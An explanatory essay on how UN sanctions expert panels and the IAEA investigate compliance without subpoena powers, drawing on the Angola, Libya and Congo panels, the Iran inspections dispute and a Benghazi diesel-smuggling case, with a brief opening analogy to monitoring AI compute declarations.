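# How expert monitoring bodies check compliance when they cannot compel information

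## What a panel of experts may ask for and what it cannot demand

The United Nations Security Council imposes sanctions to put pressure on a state, an armed group or a person without using force. It may ban arms sales to a country, freeze a company's bank accounts or stop a politician from crossing borders. Since the late 1990s, the Council has given much of the work of checking whether governments and traders comply to panels of experts, small groups of independent specialists who investigate breaches of one sanctions regime and report on them. The experts visit countries, interview witnesses and write to governments, banks and shipping companies. They cannot make anyone answer, and many of those they write to never do. A body checking what AI developers and cloud providers declare about their use of computing power would start from much the same position, unless a legislature gave it more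 authority.

### Who appoints a panel, and for how long

The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent and able to veto its decisions. For each sanctions regime, it sets up a committee of all fifteen members that decides by consensus. The delegates are diplomats in New York who often know little about arms trafficking or diamond smuggling, so the Council gives most committees a panel to do the fieldwork. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees Established by the U.N. Security Council* (Kapoor, 2024) counts fourteen regimes in force in June 2024, with nine expert bodies serving ten of the committees. Some of these bodies are called groups of experts or monitoring teams. The difference is mostly in name, although the team that follows ISIL, Al-Qaida and the Taliban has a wider and more analytical job than the rest.

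The Security Council creates a panel by resolution, sets its tasks, size and lifetime, and asks the UN Secretary-General to hire the experts. Because creating or renewing a panel is a substantive decision, any permanent member can veto it. The experts work as consultants, usually on one-year contracts, and may not take instructions from any government. They have immunity from arrest and from lawsuits over what they write on the job, but no paid leave or medical insurance. The UN keeps the contracts short so that the experts do not come to depend on the institution, but they still depend on the Council, which typically decides every year whether to renew their panel.

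The panel on Libya, set up in 2011, is a fairly typical example. In July 2022, the UN Security Council extended its mandate to 15 November 2023 in *Resolution 2644 (2022)*. The Council asked for an interim report by 15 March 2023 and, after discussion with the sanctions committee, a final report by 15 September. It also undertook to review the mandate a month before it expired. A later resolution extended the mandate to February 2025. The panel's role is advisory, so an expert may propose adding a trader to the sanctions list, but only the committee or the Council can add him.

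### The panel on Angola

The Council set up its first sanctions committee in 1968, for Rhodesia, and for decades such committees struggled to find out from New York what was crossing borders in Africa. In 1995 it created a commission of inquiry to investigate breaches of the arms embargo on Rwanda, but later panels copied the body on Angola instead.

UNITA was a rebel movement that had broken its peace agreements with the Angolan government. In three rounds between 1993 and 1998, the UN Security Council banned the sale of arms and fuel to UNITA, banned the purchase of diamonds from areas it controlled, and told states to seize its money. Few governments did much to enforce these sanctions. Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the Angola committee, asked for independent investigators, and in resolution 1237 (1999) the Council agreed to give them six months. It planned two panels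 of five, one for UNITA's money and fuel and the other for its weapons, then merged them into a panel of ten. The panel's mandate was "to collect information and investigate reports", to identify those helping UNITA evade the sanctions, and to recommend remedies, but it included no authority to order anyone to hand over a document.

The experts went to as many as thirty countries. *Due Process of Law in the Fact-Finding Work of the Security Council's Panels* (Ricart, 2008) describes how they interviewed officials, police and intelligence sources, traders, industry associations and journalists, and how Fowler and two panel members videotaped the accounts of senior UNITA defectors. The panel's report, published in March 2000, named companies, individual dealers and the serving presidents of Togo and Burkina Faso. The panel's general rule was to use only information that more than one trusted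 source had confirmed. For political leaders it wanted direct evidence backed by at least two other credible sources, and it set a comparable standard for naming anyone else outside UNITA.

Several African and European governments criticized the report's methods in the Council, with some justification. Alex Vines, a former member of the panel on Liberia, thought that it relied too heavily on the defectors. He also wrote that the panel had left out Zambia for fear of giving Angola a pretext to invade. Human Rights Watch complained that nobody had arranged a full transcript of more than fifteen hours of recorded interviews, and that the panel had not taken up Interpol's offer of an analyst. The Council still welcomed the report and noted the replies from states. In April 2000 it set up a five-member successor, which worked for almost two years and put its allegations to the people concerned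 so that they could reply.

According to Ricart, the naming greatly increased the pressure on UNITA's suppliers abroad. So the panel had produced findings that governments felt they had to answer, even though it could compel nobody. It drew on people who chose to talk, and defectors who do so usually have their own reasons. Vines's complaint about the videotapes is really about the evidence an investigator is left with when the people who hold the records can refuse to hand them over.

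### Duty, power and penalty

A duty to cooperate with a panel does not guarantee that the panel will get its information. That duty is separate from a power to compel, and both are separate from a penalty for refusal.

A duty to cooperate requires a person who holds information to provide it. A power to compel allows an investigator to order him to do so, for example through a subpoena, which is a court order to produce documents or appear as a witness. A penalty punishes him if he still refuses, and often someone other than the investigator decides on it. Tax authorities commonly have all three, since taxpayers must keep books, inspectors can demand to see them, and taxpayers who refuse are fined. The European Commission has similar powers over providers of general-purpose AI models. But each can also exist without the others. A law may require people to answer without giving anyone the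 power to compel them, or it may allow an investigator to demand information but leave the penalty to a political body that never imposes one.

Kapoor writes that UN panels of experts have neither judicial nor subpoena powers, and in 2006 the Security Council's working group on sanctions described them as "independent, expert and non-judiciary". The group's report also set out methodological standards, which the Council noted "with interest" in *Resolution 1732 (2006)* but did not make binding. Because panels cannot compel answers, they receive fewer of them, and Kapoor notes that the panel on North Korea reported in 2016 that about 40% of its requests to member states remained unanswered.

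### "Urges" and "calls upon"

Whether states must answer a panel's requests depends on the wording of the resolution. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Drafters therefore choose their verbs carefully, because a verb can show whether a provision is a binding decision or only an appeal.

The Libya resolution of 2022 uses firmer language about the sanctions themselves than about cooperation with the panel. The Council "demands full compliance" with the arms embargo (paragraph 5) and reiterates that all states "shall take the necessary measures" to keep listed people out of their territory (paragraph 9). But it "urges" all states, UN bodies and "other interested parties" to cooperate fully with the panel, in particular by supplying "any information at their disposal" on how the sanctions are working (paragraph 14). It also "calls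 upon all parties and all States" to give the panel "unhindered and immediate access" to the people, documents and sites that the panel considers relevant (paragraph 15).

The access clause uses strong language for a UN text, "unhindered and immediate", but the verb before it makes it an appeal. Lawyers have long argued over whether "calls upon" can bind a state when the Council acts, as it did here, under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace. If the drafters had wanted to leave no room for argument, they would have used "shall", as they had a page earlier. Paragraph 14 contains a second limit, because information "at their disposal" is information that a government already has. On a plain reading, the phrase does not ask a government to search a warehouse or question a shipping agent to find out what a panel wants to know.

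The Council has less direct authority over companies and private individuals than over states. They did not sign the Charter, and the Council reaches them through states, which have to turn its sanctions into national law. A panel's letter to a shipping firm is therefore only a request. The Council urges the firm to reply, as one of the "other interested parties", but does not require it to. The panel may do better to write to the government of the country where the firm has its registered office. That government may well have the power to demand the firm's records under its own law, but it can decline to use that power or take a year to do so, which leaves the panel dependent on the state's goodwill.

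A firm is also more exposed than a state because the committee can put individuals and entities on the sanctions list. Governments then freeze their assets and, as Ricart points out, banks may refuse to deal with them, which can ruin a firm that depends on foreign payments. But the ground for listing in paragraph 5 is violating the sanctions or helping others to do so, and the further grounds in paragraph 11 concern threats to Libya's peace and its political transition. Neither paragraph includes refusing to answer the panel. On this wording, a shipowner can be listed for carrying weapons, whether or not he cooperates, but not for ignoring the panel's letters. The threat of listing may still make people reply, since a firm that expects a damaging paragraph in the panel's report has good reason to give its side, though a firm with something to hide may well decide otherwise.

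### Iran and the inspectors

The obvious remedy would be a legal right to the information, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has. Its right comes from safeguards agreements that states conclude because the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty requires them to. Under these agreements, states must report their nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. This usually works. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at over 1,400 facilities, and had drawn conclusions for 179 states (Yeni Şafak, *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*).

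After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. Iran has since let inspectors into the undamaged Bushehr power plant from time to time, but it has kept them out of the bombed facilities. It has also not said what became of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% needed for a weapon.

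Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that "granting safe access to such facilities is materially impossible" because of the strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). This argument has some merit, since the agency had withdrawn its own staff and has itself called the situation unprecedented. The American delegate replied, according to Arab News, that inspectors had kept working in Ukraine throughout a worse and more constant war. Danger at bombed sites also cannot explain everything Iran has withheld, because the agency could receive an updated report on nuclear material without anyone entering a damaged tunnel. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, came closer to Iran's real position when he said that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, offering as a concession something Iran already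 owed.

A legal right to information mainly adds the ability to treat a refusal as a breach. If a government does not answer a panel under the Libya resolution, the panel can record that it did not answer. The agency can call a refusal a breach, and its Board of Governors can report the breach to the Security Council, the one body able to impose a penalty. When the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and cooperate with the agency, then passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran did not. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran again for failing to meet its safeguards obligations, but the referral has had no result so far. Russia and China, which can veto any new sanctions, voted against it, and on 17 September they vetoed the renewal of the expert panel on the existing Iran sanctions.

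The Council met on 27 October to discuss the referral. Grossi told it that giving the agency information and access was "Iran's legal obligation". Iran's representative replied that the Council had kept silent about the attacks on his country. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* described the referral as largely symbolic. In a report of 13 November, covered by Hürriyet Daily News, the agency wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. It asked for "incremental steps", which is the language of negotiation. Six days later, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling". On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, answered that the agency could not demand inspections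 while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel.

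## How a request is made and a reply is judged

Panels of experts usually start from a lead and write to whoever may hold the facts. Before publishing a finding, they normally present it to the people they intend to name and weigh the response. In 2024 the panel on Libya took most of these steps in an inquiry into the country's electricity company.

### From the lead to the finding

The state-owned General Electric Company of Libya receives public money and fuel to supply the country's power. The Libyan Audit Bureau could not audit it in 2022 or 2023 because armed men at its Tripoli headquarters refused to let the auditors in. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya identified the company as the main source of the surplus diesel that armed groups were smuggling abroad. The panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1973* (2024) describes how the panel connected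 the company's chairman, Mohamed Al-Mashay, with Abdelghani Al-Kikli, who commanded an armed group in Tripoli.

Much of the panel's evidence came from Libyan officials and members of armed groups who spoke in confidence. According to the panel, Al-Mashay had no experience in energy when he became the company's chairman in July 2022, and his appointment was one of Al-Kikli's conditions for supporting the prime minister. In March 2023 Al-Kikli and other commanders arrived at the Audit Bureau with more than twenty armed vehicles. They wanted the bureau to approve a contract for electricity meters worth over $200 million and to stop trying to oversee the company. The panel also obtained Al-Mashay's letter of appointment and a photograph of him sitting with Al-Kikli at a football club event. It wrote to the company but had received no answer when it finished its draft.

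A panel's letter to a government usually goes to the country's permanent mission, its diplomatic office at the UN in New York. The mission passes it on to whichever ministry has the information. The letter asks for a reply by a certain date, mainly because the panel has a deadline for its own report. For the 2024 report, the Libya panel counted letters that asked for a reply by 24 October and allowed one more week, because it could not add anything that arrived after 31 October to the final draft.

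A reminder is worth sending before the deadline, because a letter can sit in a mission or ministry for weeks without anyone having decided to refuse the request. If no reply comes, the Libya panel's rules for human rights cases allow it to consider telling the sanctions committee.

The panel put its preliminary findings to Al-Kikli on 30 September 2024. He replied on WhatsApp through a representative, but the panel did not change its mind. Five of its six members had to agree before it could adopt any text, and all six had to agree before it could recommend anyone for sanctions. It gave its report to the committee on 12 November, six weeks after contacting Al-Kikli. The committee considered the report on 5 December, and the UN issued it on 13 December.

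### Requests for facts and replies to accusations

The panel's letter to the company and its message to Al-Kikli belong to different stages of an inquiry. An information request seeks facts the panel lacks, often from someone who is not under suspicion. For example, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote twice to Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service, and received two replies. A request can be very specific. For a suspicious cargo flight, the panel looks for the flight plan, the aircraft's technical logbook and the weight and balance report, among other papers.

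A panel offers an opportunity to reply once it has a finding, telling the person concerned what it believes he did so that he can contradict it. In its human rights cases, the Libya panel does this "upon completion of its investigation", wherever possible, and limits the reply to the question of who was responsible. It withholds details of an incident if they could endanger a source. This makes the accusation harder to answer, because a commander who does not know which prisoner he allegedly mistreated, or on what day, can do little more than deny it.

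A panel could request information and invite a reply to an accusation in the same letter, but it would have to make clear which part was which. Suppose it asks a shipping company who loaded a container and where the ship went next. The company may answer without realising that the panel is about to name it as a smuggler. It has then replied to the information request but had no opportunity to reply to the accusation.

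### The Libya panel's rules on the opportunity to reply

The panel sets out its rules in a one-page appendix. It admits that "the mere naming" of someone in a report can harm them, so a person or company should, where possible, be able to give an account of events and support it with "concrete and specific information" to show that the conduct in question does not meet the criteria for sanctions.

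Under these rules, offering the opportunity is the norm. The panel may decide against it if there is credible evidence that the offer would unduly prejudice its investigation, including on any of these grounds:

- The person might move his assets once he knows that the panel may recommend him for sanctions.
- The panel might lose access to vital sources.
- The offer might endanger the panel's sources or its members.
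- It might gravely reduce the access of aid workers in the field.
- There is some other reason that the panel can clearly show to be reasonable and justifiable in the circumstances.

Judges have accepted the first ground even for sanctions themselves. EJIL: Talk!'s *Sanctions Under Scrutiny* cites the *Kadi II* judgment for the view that people have no right to a hearing before the UN lists them, because they would probably move their money first. This makes sense for an asset freeze, which depends on surprise, but it is a weak reason for not telling someone that the panel plans to name him without recommending a freeze.

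The last ground is much looser because it could cover almost anything and the panel itself decides when it applies. The appendix does not require the panel to tell readers which ground it has used. In its 2024 report, the panel writes that it offered an opportunity to reply to those involved in "the majority of incidents" it covered, so in some incidents it did not. Readers have to check case by case whether a reply is missing because the panel did not ask for one or because the accused did not give one.

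Under the rules, the panel should deal with the accused directly unless the circumstances are exceptional. A third party may "in no circumstances" decide, without his knowledge, whether or how much he talks to the panel. Once he has decided for himself, he may let a lawyer or his government write for him.

This rule matters because much of a panel's correspondence goes through governments. An official who receives a letter about a citizen may prefer that the citizen say nothing, or may answer for him in a way that suits the ministry. In Libya, where rival authorities hold the east and the west, a man's government may also be hostile to him. EJIL: Talk! describes the same difficulty at a later stage. People already on a sanctions list who find the public summary of their case too vague can ask the Security Council for more only through their governments, some of which want the sanctions to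 continue.

The appendix mainly covers who gets a chance to reply. It does not say how many days the accused has to do so, what the panel does with a rebuttal or how it corrects a mistake. Paragraph 28 of the standards that the UN Security Council's working group drew up in 2006 covers these points, and the panel states that it complied with those standards. The accused can enforce neither the appendix, which the panel wrote itself, nor the 2006 standards, which the Council did not make binding.

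### What counts as an answer

A reply is anything the panel receives back from the person or government it wrote to. It is responsive if it deals with what the panel asked, and true if the facts in it are correct. A ministry's letter that only acknowledges receipt is a reply but is not responsive.

Even a reply that supplies the requested document can be false. The Libya panel warns of cargo papers that give fake senders or recipients, or a customs value of zero. If an airline hands over such a manifest, the panel has to test it, for instance by checking whether the weight and packaging match the declared cargo.

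A reply can also be accurate without answering the question. Pramila Patten, who writes the UN's annual report on sexual violence in war and does not belong to a sanctions panel, described such a case in 2026. She had asked Israel repeatedly, in writing and in meetings, what it had done to put preventive measures into practice. According to Anadolu's *UN says Israel did not provide 'iota' of evidence*, she received several replies containing laws, legal frameworks and prison service policies, but "nothing on implementation". Israel's ambassador, Danny Danon, rejected her report and said that his government had invited UN representatives to check the allegations in person, but that they had chosen not to.

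Al-Kikli came closer to answering the allegations. His representative wrote that they were unfounded, that an international firm audited the electricity company's accounts, and that Al-Kikli had nothing to do with the company's internal affairs or the appointment of its chairman. The representative enclosed a list of international auditing firms. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya found the response "lacking details and credibility to contradict the Panel's findings".

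The panel was right that the message lacked detail. The list of auditors was the only part anyone could check, and it had little bearing on the finding, since a foreign firm may well have examined the company's books while gunmen kept the state's own auditors out. Al-Kikli also didn't explain the armed vehicles at the Audit Bureau. But the panel may not have asked him about them, since it describes what it put to him only as findings on his relationship with Al-Mashay.

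The panel's verdict on Al-Kikli's credibility is harder to assess, because the panel gives it in one sentence, without reasons, and does not say whether it contacted any of the auditors on the list. Al-Kikli could not see what the confidential sources had said about him. If he had played no part in the appointment, he would have had difficulty proving it.

Khalifa Haftar's Libyan Arab Armed Forces (LAAF), which control eastern Libya, gave a more specific denial. The panel had found that one of their units, the 77th company, was supplying the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitaries at war with Sudan's army. An LAAF official replied that his forces were not involved in that war and had no 77th company. The panel kept its finding and named the company's commander, the brigade above it and the place where the Sudanese fighters collected their supplies. The official's reply did address the question,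 but it was false if the panel's sources were right.

The LAAF had already sent a far longer response, of eight volumes and 556 pages, to the panel's previous report, published in 2023. The panel received this rebuttal at a meeting on 12 February 2024, months after the findings became public and too late to affect the report. The panel offered to explain its mandate, its methods and "specific aspects of its findings". In its account of the meeting, it does not say what the LAAF had argued or whether the panel had corrected anything as a result.

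If a small panel checks every page of a response that long, it loses weeks that it needs for new inquiries, but if it does not, the LAAF can claim that nobody has refuted it. Governments also reply at length. In November 2026, a UN report on the United Arab Emirates' role in Sudan's war met with "a long denial", according to the headline of PassBlue's *UN Report of Emirates' Role in Sudanese War* (2026). The length of a reply does not show whether it answers the evidence. A panel can at least publish a short summary of the reply's main points and explain which it accepts.

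### Objections to the procedure

Lawyers have long criticized panels for treating the people they name unfairly. Ricart argues that a panel's work is partly like a court's and should come with similar protections. She writes that others have mostly treated panel findings as if they carried the Security Council's authority, even though the Council does not always adopt the accompanying recommendations. A finding that no judge has reviewed can therefore harm a company, often without the company having seen the documents behind it.

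Her main example is the panel on natural resources in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which named about 160 individuals, companies and states in 2002. After protests and threats of litigation, the Council invited those named in January 2003 to send in reactions, which the UN would publish if they wished. It also asked the panel to show them, on request, the documents linking them to the plunder of the country. The panel held meetings in Nairobi that March, and the UN published 58 reactions in June.

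The panel then sorted the cases into five categories. It removed some parties from its lists after settling its concerns with them, for instance when a company agreed to be more open about its business. Its settlements with a second group were provisional and depended on promises about how they would run their companies. It referred a third group to the national offices that promote the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and a fourth to governments for further investigation. The fifth group, those who had not reacted, stayed on the lists without comment.

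This helped somewhat, but it came after publication, when the press had already spread the names. The panel also cautioned that removing a party from the list did not invalidate the panel's earlier findings, so a company could settle and have its name removed without anyone establishing whether the panel had been wrong.

The usual defence is that a panel is not a court. The Congo panel's chairman wrote that its aim had not been "to blame or condemn", but to show how plunder was feeding the war, and the Council urged states to conduct their own investigations. This defence has considerable merit. A panel cannot fine or imprison anyone, or put a name on the sanctions list. Panels would report very little if they had to meet a criminal court's standards without its powers.

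But the defence does not address the harm that publication itself causes, which the Libya panel's own rules acknowledge. The panel's next report, according to Lester (2026), in *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report*, identified three men as personally responsible for breaking the arms embargo and recommended that the committee consider sanctions against violators. If the committee lists them, they can ask a UN office called the Focal Point to pass on a request for removal. The Swiss government's *Enhancing Legitimacy UN Security Council Sanctions by Strengthening Fair and Clear Procedures* (2025) notes that the Council considerably strengthened this office in 2024, but that the more independent Ombudsperson deals only with the counter-terrorism list. Because both offices serve only people on a list, someone who is named by a panel but never listed can use neither, and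 the chance to reply before publication is more important to him.

In PassBlue's *Playing Fair With Sanctions*, Enrico Carisch, who used to investigate sanctions violations for the Security Council, criticizes a report on Yemen. The experts wrote that they had no evidence of who had supplied the Houthi movement's ballistic missiles, then declared Iran in breach of the sanctions in the next paragraph. They relied on states' general duty to take "necessary measures" against such transfers, but the Council has never defined that phrase. Offering Iran a chance to reply would not have fixed that reasoning. Eleven of the Council's fifteen members still supported a British draft resolution that repeated the accusation, but Russia vetoed it.

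Carisch wants panels to publish the evidence for and against the accused, the substance of his reply, and the conditions under which he gave it. The Libya panel did fairly well by this measure with Al-Kikli, since it printed his message in Arabic and English, though not the findings it had sent him. The mechanism that followed up the Angola report did worse. It had promised to hear the people and companies it accused of flying supplies to UNITA, but Ricart found no response from any of them in its report. Readers could not tell whether the accused had refused to answer or the experts had never asked.

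Some panel members have resisted a common set of rules. The *Compendium* of the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions records that panel members wanted clear, public methods, partly because governments would then feel safer sharing information, but that some feared further standardization would make panels less agile and independent. Their concern is reasonable when applied to methods of investigation, since a panel cannot approach an armed group in Benghazi as it would a bank in Luxembourg. But it does not explain why one panel should print the replies it receives and another leave them out.

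## How findings are proved without the subject's help

In March 2024 a police department in Haftar-controlled Benghazi posted pictures of a convoy of armoured vehicles on its official social media account. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya recognised the Titan S, a model it had never seen in the country, and worked out where in the city the convoy was. On 27 March the Panel asked the manufacturer, Inkas Vehicles of the United Arab Emirates, for information. The company did not respond, but the Panel still found a violation of the arms embargo.

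The panel needed no help because its finding was modest. It only had to show that the vehicles were military and were in Libya, and their new owners had published pictures that proved both. The pictures did not show who had sold or shipped the vehicles, and the panel did not list Inkas as having broken the embargo. To name a supplier, a panel usually has to combine evidence from several sources and decide when it has enough.

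### How strong the evidence must be

A standard of proof is the strength of evidence that a body requires before it states a finding. Criminal courts in many countries convict only if no reasonable doubt remains, while civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. The Libya panel promises "the highest achievable standard of proof", but what is achievable depends on where the panel can go, so readers can infer from the phrase that the panel did its best, but not how sure it is. The experts might open a container in a port that lets them in, but may have to settle for a satellite image and a witness if they are refused entry.

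LeBrun and Rigual (2016), in *Monitoring UN Arms Embargoes*, interviewed 17 panel experts and 11 outside analysts and UN staff. They found that the UN's guidelines on investigation had barely changed in years and that experts had developed their own methods, such as stating a level of confidence for each violation they report. The Libya panel uses words like "established", "assesses" and "likely" for much the same purpose, but does not define them in its annex on methods.

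That annex summarises the 2006 standards. They call for verified, genuine documents, concrete evidence and on-site observation, with photographs where possible. If the experts cannot inspect something in person, they look for corroboration from a second, independent source. They give more weight to people who took part in or witnessed an event than to those who heard about it. The panel looks at social media but does not treat a post as evidence unless several independent or technical sources corroborate it.

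For attacks on civilians with explosives, the panel wants at least three kinds of source from a long list that includes two eyewitnesses or victims, an organisation that has investigated the incident separately, and photographs from two unrelated sources. A crater can indicate which weapon was used, and so which side used it, and the splatter around the point where a mortar round lands shows the direction it came from. Some of this evidence can also clear people. For example, a factory's manuals may prove that it could never have made the weapon.

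The panel accepts phone records from service providers and officials' public statements more readily than other evidence, treating both as factual unless it establishes facts to the contrary. This is too generous to public statements. The panel can safely believe Haftar's forces when they post video of themselves parading foreign armoured trucks, because the admission could harm them. But a minister has every reason to announce that his port is free of smugglers, whether or not it is true.

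Confidential sources are harder for a reader to judge. If naming someone would put him in danger, the panel leaves his name out of the report and stores the evidence in secure UN archives. It may share more with the Security Council in a confidential annex. Withholding names is right in a country where militias run prisons, but a reader who sees a footnote citing "confidential sources (Libyan officials)" cannot tell whether two officials saw the same thing independently or one heard it from the other.

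The panel's five-of-six voting rule measures how far the experts agree about the evidence. Its main use is to stop one expert from blocking a finding. John Everard, a former member of the panel on North Korea, recalls in NK Pro's interview series *UN Panel of Experts* that in the panel's early years, Chinese and Russian experts obstructed its work from inside. A unanimity rule would have let any one of them veto a finding.

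### What independent sources can and cannot show

Large ships carry a transponder, part of the Automatic Identification System, that broadcasts their identity, position and course so that other ships can avoid them. Commercial databases store these signals, which lets an investigator in New York retrace a voyage from two years ago. But the crew can switch the transponder off or make it broadcast a false position (spoofing). The signal also does not prove what the ship is carrying.

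If an aircraft does not broadcast its location, tracking websites can still calculate it from the times at which four or more ground stations receive its signal. Airlines can ask some of these websites to hide their flights, and the UN Panel of Experts on Libya found that at least one airline had used a fake operating certificate to justify such a request.

Satellite images can show a tanker even when its transponder is off. But they miss a ship that arrives and leaves between two passes of the satellite, and analysts may be unsure which ship an image shows.

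Identification numbers help investigators trace ships and weapons. Each large ship has a number from the International Maritime Organization that stays with the hull when the name changes, so the panel could follow one tanker under the names Karima, Beauty Queen and Angelo 2. A weapon's manufacturer can use the serial number to look up the first buyer, if it chooses to answer, but usually knows nothing about later sales. Investigators also have to get close enough to read the number, which often depends on a government. In June 2024 Italy seized containers bound for Benghazi with hidden parts that its authorities identified as coming from a Chinese-designed drone, the Flying Loong. China told the panel that, in its preliminary view, the parts came from a scrapped disaster-relief model and were not military. When the panel finished its report, it was still waiting for Italy to let it see the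 parts.

Investigators can compare the names, addresses and dates in company registers and cargo papers. Smugglers know this, so they may forge the papers and appoint front men as directors. A register is often most useful for details that its users didn't think to hide, such as who paid the annual fee.

Bank records come closer to showing who profits, but banks protect their clients' privacy, so a panel may have to work from budgets and prices. For example, Libya's state electricity company had $3.5 billion to spend on imported diesel in 2023 and received 2.9 million tons. At that year's average import value of $903.58 a ton, the fuel was worth about $2.6 billion, leaving roughly $900 million unexplained. The panel was right to call this a "potential gap", because the calculation doesn't show whether the cause was theft or bad bookkeeping.

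Witnesses can explain things that no image shows, including who gave an order and why, but they may share an interest in the same false story. Libya's oil ministry, its National Oil Corporation and the corporation's subsidiary Brega all told the panel that fuel was reaching smugglers through the companies that supply petrol stations. Their agreement was weak corroboration because the corporation owns Brega and all three had reason to blame somebody else. The panel rejected the explanation after energy officials told it in confidence that the supply companies could not get enough fuel even for their own customers.

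Monitoring bodies also get information from other UN staff. The experts whom LeBrun and Rigual interviewed considered cooperation with peacekeeping missions fundamental to their work, though some missions helped far more than others. These experts worked best in pairs, for instance when an arms specialist and a finance specialist followed the same shipment. A one-year contract could leave as few as seven or eight months for investigation, and departing experts passed only part of their data on to their successors.

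### The indicator tables

Thousands of ships and aircraft pass near Libya, more than the Libya panel's six experts can investigate. The panel therefore uses two tables of warning signs, one for ships and one for aircraft, which it first developed for its 2021 report. Each has fourteen entries. The signs below come from those tables, and the last column gives innocent explanations that an investigator would want to rule out.

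| Sign | Why it looks suspicious | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's transponder goes silent | The crew may be hiding a port call | A fault, or fear of attack |
| A ship often changes its name, owner or flag | Someone may be hiding who controls it | Ordinary sales |
| A ship's recorded draught, its depth in the water, stays the same after loading | A loaded ship sits lower, so the crew may be hiding the cargo | The crew forgot to update the figure |
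| Containers line the edge of the deck | They may screen the cargo from view | Normal stowage |
| Many unscheduled flights suddenly use a quiet route | Someone may be running an organised supply line | A relief operation |
| A cargo aircraft leaves a civilian airport and stops at a military base on the way | It may be loading weapons | A lawful government cargo |
| A passenger flight has no tickets for sale | It may be carrying soldiers | A private charter |

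The panel requires several signs before it treats a ship or aircraft as of interest or reports a violation. It does not say how many, or whether some count for more than others. This matters because the signs often arrive together. The tanker Filiatra sailed under the Greek flag until its owner sold it in January 2023. By April it had a new owner, a new name, Aristo, and the flag of Cameroon. A checklist would count these changes as three signs, though they all came from one sale.

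The tables are a sensible way to decide where to look, but the panel also uses them as proof, for which they work less well. A ship that displays six signs may deserve an investigation, but whether it violated the embargo still depends on what it was carrying. The aircraft table also lists an operator's failure to answer the panel, which is a different kind of evidence.

### Diesel from Benghazi's old harbour

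In the largest smuggling case in the 2024 report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya could treat any cargo of diesel leaving the old harbour as illicit, whatever its papers said. Only the National Oil Corporation may export refined fuel from Libya, and it told the panel that it never exports diesel. Armed groups had placed people in senior posts at the corporation, so its statement is open to doubt, but an official who wanted to protect the smugglers is unlikely to have denied that lawful exports existed.

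Smuggling diesel out of Libya is profitable because drivers pay about ten US cents a litre at the pump and smugglers can get roughly a dollar abroad. Libya imports about 70% of its diesel at market prices and sells it to Brega for around three cents a litre. The country's reported diesel consumption rose by 66% between 2021 and 2022, to almost 6.2 million tons, while the electricity company's output did not rise in proportion to the fuel it was buying. The increase of nearly 2.5 million tons a year is more than enough to supply the trade in Benghazi, though it does not show where the fuel went.

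The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2023) identified 24 tankers taking on fuel in Benghazi. A year later, its list had grown to 48 tankers and 185 visits between March 2022 and October 2024. The panel seems to have taken many of the sightings from satellite images, since the list includes ten ships for 24 September 2023 alone.

The panel describes one tanker, the Mardi, in enough detail for readers to follow its reasoning. The ship left a Turkish yard in January 2023 with a new name and flag, and over the next twenty months it recorded no port calls apart from anchoring twice off Augusta in Sicily. It sailed between the waters around Malta and an area north-west of Benghazi, where its transponder stopped transmitting for about two weeks at a time. The panel counted fifteen of these gaps. The crew never recorded a change in draught during those twenty months, even though tracking data showed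 23 transfers of cargo or fuel with other ships at sea.

Satellite images show the Mardi in the old harbour during eleven of the fifteen gaps in its signal. This is better evidence against a technical fault than the location of the gaps. Most of them do begin close together, but the panel goes too far in saying that the signal vanished and returned in such small patches of sea that a fault was impossible. It says that neither patch was more than 53 nautical miles wide, yet by its own coordinates one gap began about 80 miles from the centre and another almost 140.

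The people involved gave conflicting accounts. Operation Irini, the European Union's naval mission off Libya, hailed the Mardi on 31 August 2023, and its master replied that he had been at sea since January and that technical difficulties had stopped the ship's transponder from working. Images from May and July show the ship in Benghazi. The following year, the sole shareholder of the company that owned the Mardi wrote to the panel that he had chartered the ship out, and that the charterer had told him it stopped at Benghazi for provisions and cheap repairs. The panel did not believe that the ship went there for provisions, because it stayed too long and came more often in 2024. But the letter, which came from the owner's side, confirmed the visits that the master had denied.

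The panel writes only that the Mardi's cargo was "most likely" diesel, and none of this proves that it was. Its evidence for diesel comes from the wider trade. Trucks brought fuel to ships in the harbour, and smugglers pumped it through concealed pipes from the nearby oil terminal. The panel obtained a bill of lading (a cargo receipt) for a shipment of diesel from Benghazi, which the National Oil Corporation confirmed was forged. The panel also found a tender offering 15,000 tons of Benghazi diesel for delivery to Turkey, and checked it with a company that had received the offer and turned it down.

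The best evidence of cargo comes from the Aristo. In November 2023 Italy seized the ship while it was pumping more than a million litres of diesel into another ship without customs papers. Its transponder had been off for a month on the approach to Benghazi, and an image from the old harbour on 11 November shows what the panel thought was "likely" the Aristo. Neither Italy nor the operator of the receiving ship replied to the panel's questions.

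The panel used registers to establish who ran the tanker Mardi. Its owner, Atlantida Shipping, was a Marshall Islands company that gave an address in Mumbai where no such firm existed. The telephone number on the ship's registration belonged to Aleksandros Cenevezoz, a Greek and Turkish national, and the email address belonged to another company that he wholly owned. The panel linked him to at least ten other tankers in the trade through shared addresses, companies in his name and registration fees he had paid. It concluded that he was at the forefront of a network that had exported about 450,000 tons.

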